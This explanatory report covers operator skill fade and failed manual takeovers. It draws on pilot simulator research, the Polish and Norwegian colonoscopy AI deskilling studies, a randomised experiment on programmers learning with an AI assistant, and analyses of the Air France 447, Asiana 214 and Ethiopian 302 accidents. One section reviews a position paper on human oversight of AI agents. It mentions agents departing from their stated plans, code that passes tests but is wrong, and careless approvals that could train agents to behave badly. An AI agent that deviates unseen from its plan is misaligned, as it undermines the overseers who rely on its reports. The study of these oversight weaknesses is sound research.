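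Haslbeck and Hoermann did not assign pilots to fleets at random, so the long-haul and short-haul pilots may differ in age, rest and the aircraft they fly, as well as in practice. Practice is still the most likely explanation for the gap between fleets, because recent practice predicted performance better than several measures of experience did.

The relatively encouraging findings on hand control may not apply to every trade. Casner and colleagues warned that their findings depend on pilots having mastered these skills to begin with, and that cuts to early training could invalidate the results. An operator who joined a plant after it was automated may never have reached that level.

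### Performance at the moment of takeover

People can also take over badly even when they used the skill only minutes earlier. In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris gave volunteers a navigation task and an expert system, a program that suggested decisions or made them. When the program failed, people who had left the decisions to it were slower to decide for themselves and understood the situation less well than those who had kept more control. The experiment was far too short for skill fade to explain the difference. Endsley and Kiris attributed it mainly to switching from actively working through information to passively receiving it.

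A 2014 review of 18 experiments by Onnasch and colleagues supports the lumberjack model, in which more automation helps with routine work but makes failures worse. They found that the harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose what to do. On this evidence, an operator is better placed to take over from a system that predicts a tank's level than from one that decides when to open the valve.

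The main evidence on the other side is Jamieson and Skraaning's study of nuclear crews, who coped no worse with more automation. It deserves weight because a licensed operator with years of plant knowledge, written procedures and colleagues nearby may regain an understanding of the situation much faster than a volunteer who learned a computer task that morning. But as Wickens and colleagues objected, the crews never had to take over from their guidance software.

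Casner's pilots come closer to the missing case because they were professionals who had to fly without the flight computer, and their navigation suffered badly. But they knew beforehand that it was off, so their errors are better evidence of faded skill than of a difficult takeover. The study also had no comparison group of pilots who had spent their careers in less automated aircraft.

An experiment could settle the dispute by putting experienced crews in a realistic simulator, giving them different amounts of automation and then cutting it without warning. Jamieson and Skraaning did all but the last step. The trade-off is well supported for simple laboratory tasks but remains unproven for professional control rooms.

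### Out of practice or out of the loop

Skill fade and the out-of-the-loop problem can produce the same failure, but an operator can have one without the other. Suppose an operator successfully ran a pump station by hand last week. Tonight the automation trips, and she doesn't know that it had been running a second pump for hours to make up for a leak. She restarts one pump, as she did last week, and the water level keeps falling. More practice at restarting pumps would not have helped her. A display showing how much the automation was compensating might have, or a few minutes to look around before she had to act.

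Her colleague has watched the screens all evening and knows about the leak, but he last operated the local controls six years ago. He knows he needs both pumps but can't remember how to start the second without tripping the first. He needs practice to regain that skill, not a better display, and enough of it to cover diagnosis as well as handling.

Each problem also makes the other worse. Operators who no longer know how the plant behaves take longer to work out what it is doing, and those who rarely pay attention to it get no mental rehearsal. The mind-wandering pilots may have had both problems, which is one reason their errors are hard to interpret.

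A simulator can help to distinguish faded skills from poor situation awareness. An instructor can give an operator two failures of similar difficulty, one with an abrupt takeover and one with 20 minutes to study the plant first. If she copes only with the extra time, the main problem is situation awareness, and the plant needs better displays, earlier warnings or a more active role for its operators. If she fails both times, she probably needs practice.

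## Does working with AI erode skill in the same way?

Most of the evidence on skill loss comes from people who used machines that follow fixed rules, or who stopped practising. AI tools now do some of the looking, diagnosing and writing that professionals used to do, and these tasks rely on the thinking skills that usually fade first. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how this affects people. The best-known result concerns doctors who look for growths in the bowel, and later studies have not confirmed it. The evidence that AI can stop people from learning something new is stronger, but it comes from tasks that took about an hour.

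### Polish doctors with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and a higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention. AI tools can mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well endoscopists detected adenomas without AI after they had started using it for some patients.

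Four Polish centres introduced the tool in late 2021, and from then on it was switched on or off according to the date of the examination. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided examinations from about three months before the tool arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when doctors were getting used to the tool. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

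This doesn't look like ordinary skill fade. The 19 endoscopists had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Even after the AI arrived, they did nearly half of their examinations without it, so they were still getting plenty of practice. Budzyń and colleagues suspected that the endoscopists had come to rely on the AI and were less motivated, less focused and less responsible when it was off. They cited an experiment by Troya and colleagues, in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used AI. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's marker may keep waiting when the AI is off. Her problem would then be attention, and she might do well if someone reminded her to search the whole picture.

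The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before (0.063 compared with 0.062). This is only mildly reassuring, because advanced adenomas are rare and the confidence interval includes a drop of about half.

### What else changed that winter

Much else changed between the two periods, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of those changes from the effect of AI. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The four centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. The doctors may also have hurried, but Budzyń and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no data on how long each inspection of the bowel took.

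The unaided patients in the second period were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 rather than 62. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for this, but only by splitting patients into under 60 and 60 or over, which treats a patient of 30 like one of 59. However, more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, and more had sedation, both of which should have raised the rate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends to the possible explanations.

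The results with the AI switched on raise a further doubt. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. Yet a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, had found that AI raises the rate by about 8 percentage points. The doctors may have become so much less attentive that even AI couldn't make up for it, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues prefer an explanation of the first kind, and suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because it had already made the doctors' unaided work worse. The second explanation is at least as plausible. The gap between the AI-assisted examinations and the earlier ones was also small enough to be due to chance after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

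Chance may also have exaggerated the main result. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 percentage points. An unusually high rate over three months is likely to fall in the next three even without AI, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a more favourable interpretation, skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest. An endoscopist might spend less effort on scanning every frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. The study measured few of the things that might have improved, so it can't show whether this happened. Reallocation could make care better overall while the AI is working, but when the AI fails,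 the doctor is still worse at the part she has given up.

Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant to generate hypotheses, and that researchers still needed to find out whether the effect was real. A more conclusive trial would randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI over the same months, then test both groups without it. Changes in season, screening policy or waiting lists would affect both groups alike.

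### Later studies found no lasting loss

The main follow-up is a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. This is a convenient substitute for counting adenomas because it doesn't require laboratory results.

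The six experienced endoscopists found such a polyp in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Three doctors did better at the end than at the beginning, and three did worse. The trial therefore found no sign of lasting deskilling in this group, but it didn't rule out a moderate loss. The confidence interval for the odds ratio between the first and last phases ran from 0.76 to 1.12, and its lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

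Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 matched cases and found that detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial, welcomed the result but noted that the study team included people who had developed the AI system. Pedersen and colleagues pointed out that doctors may improve over three years simply through experience, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

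Pedersen and colleagues suggested that their result and the Polish one could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they were tested without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Deskilling might therefore wear off once doctors stop using AI.

Even a temporary loss of skill would matter for an override. When an AI system fails, the people who take over had been relying on it until then, so their position is more like that of the Polish doctors than the Norwegian ones. They may recover their old standard within weeks, but they need it on the first day. The Polish study is more relevant to that first day, even though the Norwegian trial was better designed.

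### Programmers who never learned the skill

Endoscopists who started using AI already knew how to find polyps, but a newcomer who has always had AI may never learn. Bainbridge saw the same danger for later generations of plant operators. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI impairs learning in a randomised experiment. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there.

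They recruited 52 programmers who used the Python language at least once a week but had never used Trio, an add-on for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could ask a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. All of them then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points. The paper describes the gap as 17%, however, and Anthropic's summary lists averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The difference in scores was 0.74 standard deviations and statistically significant (p = 0.01). The AI group wasn't significantly faster, although all 26 of its members finished the second task, compared with 22 of the 26 people working without AI.

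The largest gap was in debugging, which means finding out why code doesn't work. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. If so, AI removed the part of the work that people learn from. This is worrying for overrides, because a person who takes over from a failed system usually has to start by finding out what is wrong.

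These programmers finished a task without acquiring the skill that people normally acquire by doing it, which is different from losing a skill they already had. A manager who looked only at the finished tasks would have seen nothing wrong, and might have preferred the AI group because everyone in it finished. Shen and Tamkin also describe a related study by Wiles and colleagues, who gave AI to consultants without technical training so that they could do data science. The consultants lost their new abilities when they no longer had the AI, which Wiles and colleagues compared to an exoskeleton.

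How people used the AI made a large difference in the Trio experiment. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
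| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The people in the last three rows used AI and still learned. But most of them did only about as well as the average programmer without AI, and the one group that clearly did better had only two people. People also chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or better at learning, so telling everyone else to ask more questions might not raise their scores as much.

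The experiment has other limits. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap would last for months or close after a week of using Trio. Shen and Tamkin told participants to work as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee, which gave them little reason to learn. The quiz required no coding, so it measured how well people understood Trio rather than whether they could program with it unaided.

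### Can programmers still work without AI?

In the first of Shen and Tamkin's early trials, which had 39 participants, 35% of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, which had 107, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. Paid online workers have good reason to take shortcuts, so these results show how strongly they preferred AI, not that they needed it.

A later trial, with 20 people and screen recording, is harder to dismiss. Only 60% of those without AI finished both tasks in time, compared with 90% of those with it. Several got stuck on ordinary Python unrelated to Trio, such as formatting text or handling errors, although everyone in the study said they used the language every week. Shen and Tamkin had to add hints before running the main experiment. These results are consistent with faded skill, but nobody had tested these people before they started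 using AI, and programmers looked up such details on the web long before AI could supply them.

The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure what engineers can do without it. Anthropic stated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day and still does, while an AI now adds 400. The AI's share is 80%, yet the engineer gets as much practice as before. If she has stopped writing code and the AI produces all of it, she may well be losing the skill, but the only way to find out is to have her work without the AI.

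*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023) describes an accounting firm that discovered its staff had lost skills when it removed the software that had been doing part of their work. One firm can't show how common this is, but the loss there stayed hidden for as long as the automation kept running. A water utility in the same position might first notice the loss during a cyberattack, when its operators could face a physical danger that the accountants didn't, such as a tank about to overflow.

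### Does overseeing AI agents make people worse at it?

Programmers increasingly use AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, such as editing files and running code, and may stop to ask for approval. The programmer's job then consists largely of checking the agent's work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of AI weakens the abilities that checking requires, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". It is a position paper that draws on other people's research and reports no new experiment.

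Mitchell and colleagues have fairly good evidence that people often oversee agents badly. An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and users who have to approve one step after another stop paying attention. In one study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. These assumptions are sensible most of the time, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss an error, which is when oversight is supposed to help.

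None of this shows that anyone has lost an ability. A developer who approves the fortieth request without reading it may be as capable as she was at the first, and a break or fewer requests might restore her attention.

Mitchell and colleagues base their claims about lost ability mainly on research into other kinds of work. They cite Bainbridge, studies that link AI use to weaker critical thinking, and an early finding that people who wrote essays with a language model had less brain connectivity. Applying this research to people who supervise agents is an inference. It is reasonable for beginners, since Shen and Tamkin's AI users were worst at debugging, which overseers need to catch faulty code. It is more doubtful for experts, because the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether experienced people suffer a lasting loss of skill.

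Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, careless approvals could teach the agents to behave badly, which would make the overseers' job even harder. The researchers propose changes to interfaces and work routines to counter the decline.

Researchers could test the central claim directly by planting the same kinds of error in an agent's work when people start supervising it and again six months later, then comparing those people with colleagues who had kept doing the work by hand. Both times, they would need to test people who were rested and had plenty of time, because fatigue could otherwise look like lost ability.

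### When losing the skill is acceptable

There is a reasonable case for worrying less. AI can help people while they learn, as some of the Trio programmers found. The seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial also did better with AI, finding a polyp in 39.5% of examinations compared with 31.9% before. After the AI was removed, the figure was still 36.3%, but this doesn't show that they had learned from it. They saw older patients in the last phase, and the improvement almost disappeared after adjustment for such differences. Some of them also did very few examinations in that phase, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

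People may also stop needing a skill. Shen and Tamkin expect that as AI coding tools spread, remembering the exact wording of a command will matter less and designing whole systems will matter more. Few people would want engineers to practise long division in case every calculator broke. Keeping up an old skill takes time away from more useful ones, so an employer has to decide which skills are worth maintaining.

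That decision depends on what happens when the tool fails. A clinic whose AI is down can postpone routine colonoscopies or do them without it, perhaps missing a few more polyps. A programmer can usually wait until the service is back. Power grid operators can't wait, so they need to keep the skills for running the grid, even if they hardly ever use them. Even where waiting is possible, people may need some of the old skill to notice when the tool is wrong, because there is no alert when an AI misses a polyp.

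None of these studies tested people who run water plants or power grids, and the results may not fully apply to them. The Polish doctors worked without AI on many days, while an operator whose AI runs on every shift would get much less practice and might lose more skill. But an AI that only suggests a pump setting leaves the operator to make the change, which keeps some of the skill in use. To find out how much skill its operators lose, a utility would have to measure their unaided performance before it installs the AI, so that it has a baseline for later comparison.

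## What do Air France 447 and other air accidents show about taking over by hand?

Pilots in a simulator test know that something is likely to go wrong, whereas aircraft recorders capture takeovers that nobody expected. The best-documented failed takeover is that of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Search teams recovered its recorders from the ocean floor 23 months later. The main account is *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority.

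### Four minutes and 23 seconds

The aircraft was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud. The captain had gone to rest a few minutes earlier, which is normal on long flights, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The pilot flying was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours. The pilot monitoring was 37 and had 6,547.

An A330 measures airspeed with three Pitot probes, tubes that face the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked all three. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the autopilot and automatic thrust control switched off.

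The fault also changed how the flight controls worked. Normally, the computers stop pilots from raising the nose so far that the aircraft stalls, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Without reliable airspeed readings, the computers switched to a mode called alternate law, which in this case did not prevent stalls.

| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Altitude | What happened |
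|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 35,000 ft | The pilot flying takes the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 0:05 | about 35,000 ft | The stall warning sounds briefly |
| 0:11 | climbing | The monitoring pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 0:31 | about 37,000 ft | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 0:46 | about 37,500 ft | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds |
| about 1:00 | about 38,000 ft | All three speed displays agree again |
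| 1:37 | about 35,000 ft | The captain returns; the aircraft is falling at 10,000 ft a minute |
| 3:27 | about 10,000 ft | The pilot flying remarks on the altitude |
| 4:23 | sea level | The aircraft hits the water |

Within about ten seconds, the pilot flying had raised the nose to 11 degrees. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, which it could do at that height only by losing speed. His colleague noticed the climb and asked him several times to go down. The pilot flying lowered the nose enough to slow the climb but not stop it. When the stall warning returned, he selected full thrust and pulled the nose up again.

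When the captain returned, the air was meeting the wings at more than 40 degrees. BEA thought that only a very determined crew that understood the situation might still have recovered the aircraft. The captain would have had to work out what was wrong while many alarms were going off, without having seen how the problem began.

The control surfaces moved as the pilots commanded throughout, and the engines responded normally. BEA simulated about the first 50 seconds without the pilot's inputs and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left but hardly changed height. The pilots therefore had to do very little at first. If they had kept the wings level and the nose roughly where it was, they would have had correct speed readings again in about a minute.

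### What the crew did not do

Air France's procedure for unreliable airspeed was to turn off the autopilot, the automatic thrust and the flight director's steering cues, then set the nose angle and thrust from a table of values that keep the aircraft level. This works because a given nose angle and thrust produce a predictable speed, even if nobody can read it. Both co-pilots said they had lost the speed readings, but neither called for the procedure.

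The crew of flight 447 also never tried to recover from the stall. Recovery means pushing the nose down until the wings meet the air at a shallower angle, which pilots learn in their first few hours of training. Almost all the pilots who set off the stall warning in Casner and colleagues' simulator lowered the nose, but the pilot of flight 447 added power and raised it. Nobody in the cockpit mentioned the stall warning or the shaking that came with it.

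The BEA attributed the pilot's first movements to surprise, made worse by his worries about the weather and his lack of practice at that height. It couldn't say with confidence why he kept pulling. He may have been concentrating on the aircraft's rolling, or acting on his earlier wish to climb above the cloud. He may also have thought the aircraft was going too fast. He later said he had the impression of speed, and he tried to extend the air brakes.

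Several cues supported that mistake. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, and pilots had learned to associate shaking with both overspeed and stalls. The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but the screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. The flight director disappeared and came back, and around the time of the second stall warning it was showing a nose-up command.

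The stall warning was misleading. It switched off when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the angle readings as invalid. Once the aircraft was falling steeply, pulling back on the stick could stop the warning and pushing forward could restart it. At least twice, the pilot appears to have pulled back in response to the warning, and it stopped. The alert for leaving the assigned altitude had already sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning.

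The two co-pilots also failed to work as a team. The captain had implicitly left the less experienced one, who was flying, in charge, but the other soon took the lead without either of them saying so. Neither could easily see how the other was moving his control stick. The monitoring pilot told his colleague to descend but gave him no nose angle or altitude to aim for. He took control himself after about a minute and a half, and the pilot flying took it back almost immediately without saying so. Air France had not trained co-pilots to handle an emergency together without a captain, and no rule required it to.

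### Was the skill lost or never learned?

According to the BEA, neither co-pilot on flight 447 had any in-flight training in flying by hand at high altitude or in using the unreliable-airspeed procedure there. People often cite the accident as proof that autopilots make pilots forget how to fly, but the training records fit another explanation at least as well, which is that the co-pilots had never been taught these skills.

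The pilot flying had practised the procedure in a simulator four months before the accident, and his colleague about six months before. But the exercise was set just after take-off, with the normal flight controls and no alarms, and the pilots knew the scenario in advance. The real failure came in cruise, with the protections gone and a stream of messages. BEA thought these differences might explain why the crew didn't connect the failure with the procedure. Repeating the same exercise every month might not have helped much.

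At cruising altitude, the wings are already close to the angle that triggers the stall warning, so a stick movement that would be harmless near the ground can set it off. The co-pilots had practised approaching a stall only at about 10,000 feet, when they were expecting it.

Fading skill may still explain part of what happened. Both co-pilots had once learned to recognise and recover from a stall. After that, they covered stalls in only one or two simulator sessions, when they qualified on the Airbus A320 in 1998 and 2004. BEA pointed out that the safety system relied on pilots remembering these skills for years with almost no practice. BEA found no convincing evidence in airline training that they did.

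The airline had already received a more general warning from an internal commission, which reviewed two decades of incidents after an accident in Toronto in 2005. The commission reported that some long-haul pilots, and some who had trained directly for airline flying, had weak piloting abilities. It also noted a marked loss of general aeronautical knowledge. These findings are equally consistent with skill fade and with pilots never having learned enough. Distinguishing between the two would require testing the same pilots at different times.

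The captain's record fits neither explanation well. He had practised a stall from 33,000 feet and studied flight at 35,000 feet when he qualified on earlier aircraft, yet he did not identify Flight 447's stall either. That training was at least 12 years old, but he had also missed the first minute and a half of the emergency, so his failure shows little about how well he remembered it.

### Thirteen crews that kept control

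To find out whether another crew would have done the same, BEA studied 13 other flights on which an A330 or the similar A340 lost its airspeed readings or displayed wrong ones in cruise. It used crew reports and recorded data from five airlines. All 13 crews kept the aircraft within its safe limits, and altitude mostly varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. Five crews deliberately descended after a stall warning, one of them by 3,500 feet.

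These crews did not have an obviously easier task than the crew of flight 447. All the aircraft were in cloud and turbulence, and the autopilot disconnected every time. On 12 of the 13 flights, the controls stayed in alternate law until landing. The stall warning sounded on nine. The longest continuous loss of speed readings lasted three minutes and 20 seconds, whereas no speed display on flight 447 was wrong for much more than a minute.

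BEA found no sign that any of the 13 successful crews had followed the procedure either, even the part pilots are supposed to know by heart, and four had not recognised the problem as unreliable airspeed. All 13 coped because they concentrated on flying and either held the nose at a normal cruising angle or descended. Failure to follow the procedure therefore can't by itself explain why Air France 447 crashed and the other 13 flights did not, and the important difference was Air France 447's sustained climb.

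BEA also examined reports and statements from 17 similar events, two of which were among the 13. Pilots said the situation was hard to analyse, and few had called for the procedure. Many thought the stall warning made no sense. BEA concluded that other crews might well have ignored the first brief warning on flight 447, as its pilots did.

One earlier flight came closer to the pattern of the accident. In November 2003, ice blocked at least two probes on an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM at 36,000 feet. Both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them with the stick all the way back, and set off the stall warning several times. They responded by pushing the nose down hard. For four minutes, their inputs made the forces on board swing between almost twice normal gravity and slightly less than zero, but the altitude changed by less than 600 feet. BEA left this flight out of the 13 because it had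 no report from the crew.

A pilot's first reaction can therefore be as bad as on flight 447 without causing a crash, provided he responds to the stall warning. But the 13 flights can't show how often crews fail, because they were only the ones with enough data to study. BEA knew of several others.

The successful outcomes may have made the accident more likely. Before 2009, Air France, Airbus and the regulators knew that the probes could freeze. They considered the risk under control because a procedure existed and no crew had strayed far from its flight path. They had not noticed that crews repeatedly failed to use the procedure. A manager who sees only that each flight landed safely can easily assume that the crew used the fallback procedure and that it worked.

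### Changes to training and to the aircraft

BEA made 41 safety recommendations, on subjects from pilot training to search and rescue. It wanted pilots to practise approaching and recovering from a stall by hand, including at high altitude. It also wanted instructors to build surprise into simulator sessions, because pilots who know what is coming learn little about how they react to a shock. Air France began extra sessions that summer, in which crews flew at high altitude in alternate law and landed without airspeed readings.

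Many of the other recommendations concerned faults in the aircraft that better manual skills would not have corrected. BEA asked regulators to consider an instrument showing the angle at which the wings meet the air, a clear message when the speeds disagree, and a visual stall warning alongside the audible one. It also asked them to review why the stall warning stops at low speed and why the flight director comes back automatically.

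The accident also raised doubts about how regulators decide that a failure is tolerable. They had classified the loss of all airspeed readings as "major", and not as more severe, partly because they expected pilots to steady the aircraft and identify the problem quickly. BEA concluded that the accident did not support those expectations. Test pilots from the European regulator later repeated the failure in an Airbus simulator and confirmed the original classification. This is limited reassurance, because test pilots studying a known failure are unlikely to be as surprised as a crew at night over the ocean.

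### What the courts decided about blame

BEA's job was to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. French prosecutors charged Air France and Airbus with manslaughter. According to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026), Air France was accused of failing to train crews for iced probes despite knowing the risk. Airbus was accused of doing too little to warn airlines and crews urgently about the fault, or to ensure that pilots trained for it.

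Bir (2026) reported in *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash* that a first court acquitted both companies of the criminal charges in April 2023, although they remained civilly liable. That court found that the companies had made mistakes, but did not find it proven that those mistakes caused the crash.

The appeal ran for eight weeks between September and December 2025, and the judges re-examined all the evidence. To Vima's *Ένοχες για ανθρωποκτονία Airbus και Air France 17 χρόνια μετά* (2026) explains that prosecutors had to prove that the companies were negligent and that their negligence led to the crash. The prosecutors asked for convictions on appeal, although they had asked the first court to drop the charges.

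On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), the court held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the first court had ignored the chain of causes in which the pilots acted, and that the companies could have avoided the disaster if each had fully grasped how serious the failure was. Airbus had emphasised the crew's erratic behaviour and poor decisions.

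The conviction was a judgment about responsibility, so it doesn't contradict BEA's finding that the pilots' inputs destabilised the aircraft. On the court's reasoning, a company cannot escape blame simply because a pilot made the last mistake. This matters for any system with a human backup, because the person who fails to take over will usually have made the last visible mistake. But the conviction alone doesn't mean that the judges upheld every accusation about training.

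Both sides of the argument can cite the 13 other flights. Airbus could point out that crews with the same fault had kept control, so the fault did not make a crash inevitable. The families could reply that the crews' repeated confusion was a warning the companies should have acted on. Air France had been reporting the incidents to Airbus since July 2008. That November it sent its pilots a note that described six of them but did not restate the procedure. It decided to replace the probes in April 2009, and the first new ones arrived six days before the crash, but the lost aircraft still had the old type.

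Both companies said they would appeal the conviction, AP reported. The appeal would consider points of law rather than what happened in the cockpit, according to To Vima.

### Asiana 214: a pilot who took over only half the job

On 6 July 2013, four years after flight 447, an Asiana Airlines crew crashed a fault-free Boeing 777 while approaching San Francisco in clear weather. The airport's radio beam for vertical guidance was out of service, so the pilots had to judge the descent without it. The pilot flying was an experienced captain, but he was new to the 777 and had an instructor beside him.

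The aircraft was too high, and the pilot selected an autopilot mode that made it start climbing towards a preset altitude. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In that mode, moving the levers to idle also stopped the automatic throttle from controlling the speed. He believed the throttle would still add power if the aircraft became too slow, and nobody in the cockpit noticed in time that it wasn't doing so. The speed fell more than 30 knots below the target, and the aircraft hit a sea wall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

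The pilot had taken over the flight path without realizing that nothing was controlling the speed. This was a failure of situation awareness, and practice in moving the controls would not by itself have taught him what the throttle was doing. US investigators blamed the crew for managing the approach and monitoring the speed poorly, and also cited the complexity of the automation and how Boeing and Asiana had explained it.

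Skill also mattered. The investigators noted that Asiana encouraged pilots to use the automation fully and gave them little chance to fly by hand on ordinary flights. Pilots who are used to controlling speed themselves have a reason to keep checking it, and the investigators thought more manual practice in the 777 would probably have helped the pilot notice the falling speed.

### Ethiopian 302: a wheel that was too hard to turn

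On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the manual control itself became almost unusable. The Boeing 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. A sensor failed almost at once, and its false readings caused an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly by moving the stabiliser, the large horizontal surface at the tail.

Boeing's remedy was to cut the electric power to the stabiliser and turn it by hand, using a cockpit wheel connected to it by cables. The crew cut the power, and the first officer tried the wheel but reported that it didn't work. The aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the wheel extremely hard to turn. The pilots then appear to have switched the power back on, perhaps to use the electric controls. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing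 everyone on board.

An inspector who tried the wheel on a parked aircraft would have found nothing wrong with it. The wheel became harder to turn at high speed, and the fault made high speed more likely by pushing the nose down. Training can't enable pilots to overcome a force beyond their strength, so an override needs to be tested under the loads it will face in the emergency it is meant for.

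The crew still affected those loads by leaving the engines close to take-off power. French and US investigators who commented on the official Ethiopian report argued that this made the forces much greater. Slowing down earlier might have kept the wheel usable, but the pilots would have had to think of this while alarms sounded and they pulled back hard to keep the nose up.

Another crew had already used the same override successfully. In October 2018 the pilots of a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia had trouble with MCAS, cut the power to the stabiliser and adjusted it by hand for the rest of the flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot was also in the cockpit. The crew did not fully describe the problem in the maintenance log. The next day the same aircraft crashed with a different crew, killing all 189 people on board.

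### Takeovers that nobody counts

The successful Lion Air flight became well known only because a crash followed it. When a crew takes over smoothly, the only record may be a line in a log, so accident reports can't show how often takeovers fail.

Safety reporting systems can miss many incidents. Between May 2008 and March 2009, Air France's A330 and A340 crews filed nine safety reports about unreliable airspeed. After the accident, the airline searched its recorded flight data and found six more incidents, according to BEA. The captains had written these up for the maintenance staff, but had described the symptoms only partly or not at all. The safety reporting system had therefore missed six of the 15 incidents, or 40%, even though the airline was already looking into the problem.

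The crash was the only disaster among the 16 known cases. Even if these cases were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would be about 0.2% to 30%. They were not a random sample, because the airline searched its data only after the crash.

An airline could get a better count by searching its flight data for every unexpected autopilot disconnection, whether or not the crew reported it, and could measure how far the aircraft then strayed from its path. The count would include uneventful takeovers as well as close calls like the TAM flight. The data would not show what the pilots had understood, so somebody would have to interview them while they still remembered.

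## When utilities and factories had to go manual, did it work?

When automation fails, pilots have seconds or minutes to take over, but water plant operators usually have hours because water stored in a tower keeps flowing by gravity after the pumps stop. In the best-known attacks on utilities and factories since 2015, people mostly kept the service going or restored it within hours. But most accounts of these attacks come from the organisations that were attacked, which use "manual" for anything from reading gauges to starting a pump by hand.

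### Braham and its water tower

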